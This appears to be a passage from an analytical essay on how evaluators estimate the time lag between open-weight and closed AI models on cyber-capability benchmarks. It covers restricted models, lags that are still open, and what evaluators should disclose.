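Many comparisons include only closed models that anyone can buy. Suppose a developer starts selling a model that scores 50 in January, gives a few partners a restricted model that scores 60 in March, and starts selling a model that also scores 60 in May. If an open-weight model reaches 60 in September, it is four months behind the public models, but six months behind when the restricted model is included.

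OpenAI's o3 shows how much the choice of date can affect the reported gap. Epoch AI's data list o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, which came out on 27 January 2026, scored slightly higher than o3. It lagged o3 by about nine months counting from o3's release date, or about 13 months from the publication date.

Leaving out a restricted model doesn't always change the lag. CAISI's comparison for V4 Pro covers only publicly released models, so it excludes Mythos Preview. CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Adding Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from April 2026, would not change when the closed frontier passed V4 Pro's level, but it would increase the gap in points and could make the American trend line steeper.

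Restricted models belong in the comparison if the lag is meant to show how much time defenders have, since some defenders can use these models. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Public models are the better comparison for measuring what criminals gain from downloading an open-weight model instead of paying for a closed one.

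Unreleased models are harder to account for because outsiders may not know they exist. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of the gap may be too small because leading closed developers don't always release their best models. In Mediafax's article, Alex Zenla, co-founder of the security company Edera, made the same point about the Vals tests. On 5 November, OpenAI announced another restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, so the company's best model for hacking may already have been stronger than the one that scored 81%.

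### Ignoring leads that are still open

An open-weight model's lag behind a closed model is known only once it has caught up. Suppose closed models come out in January, March and June. Open models match the January model in May, four months later, and the March model in August, five months later. By the end of December, no open model has matched the June model.

An evaluator who averages only the completed lags gets four and a half months. But the June model has already been ahead for six months, so the average for all three will be at least five. If the June model takes a full year to match, the average will be seven. The models that are hardest to match stay out of the calculation longest, so averaging only completed lags underestimates the typical lag.

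Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They record that each of these patients survived for at least as long as the study followed them, and use statistical methods that account for this, because dropping them would make survival times look too short. Evaluators of AI models could do the same by listing every leading closed model and how long it has been ahead so far.

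UK AISI's figures of four to seven months for the gap come from closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had matched, the newest of them from February 2026. No open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which had been out for about three months. The comparison contains no data on how long open models take to match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, so it doesn't show that defenders would have four to seven months before open models caught up with it.

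The highest score for a closed model in Epoch's data for May 2026 was about 159, for GPT-5.5 Pro. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's gap of eight points covers the first five months of the year, so estimating the gap for December would require new scores for the open-weight models.

### What an evaluator should disclose

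STREAM, a standard published in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, covers part of what readers need. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded the test, which version of the model they tested and how they elicited its abilities. They also report statistical uncertainty, compare the results with human performance and explain how the results support their conclusions. Most of this information would be just as useful in a report on tests of hacking ability.

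But STREAM is designed to help readers judge the evaluation of a particular model. It doesn't cover how evaluators chose one open-weight model out of many, which closed models they left out, or how they converted scores into months, so they could follow it closely and still publish a misleading lag.

An evaluator should report how many open and closed models it tested, including those with unpublished results, and whether it retested the top-scoring model, so that readers can correct for high scores that are partly luck. It should also say whether it chose the benchmarks before seeing any scores, which restricted models it included, and whether it dated those models by announcement, first access or public release.

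The rule for a match needs to be precise enough for someone else to apply. Epoch AI does this well, since it publishes its rule, the result under a stricter rule, and the underlying scores. UK AISI says only that the models performed comparably, so outsiders can't tell how close two scores had to be to count as comparable.

UK AISI could add the missing information to its July comparison in a short table. It would list the open-weight models from 2025 and any others tested in 2026, with each model's lag on short tasks and on networks. V4 Pro's lag on the networks would be given as "more than seven months". Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have their own rows, marked "not yet matched after three months".
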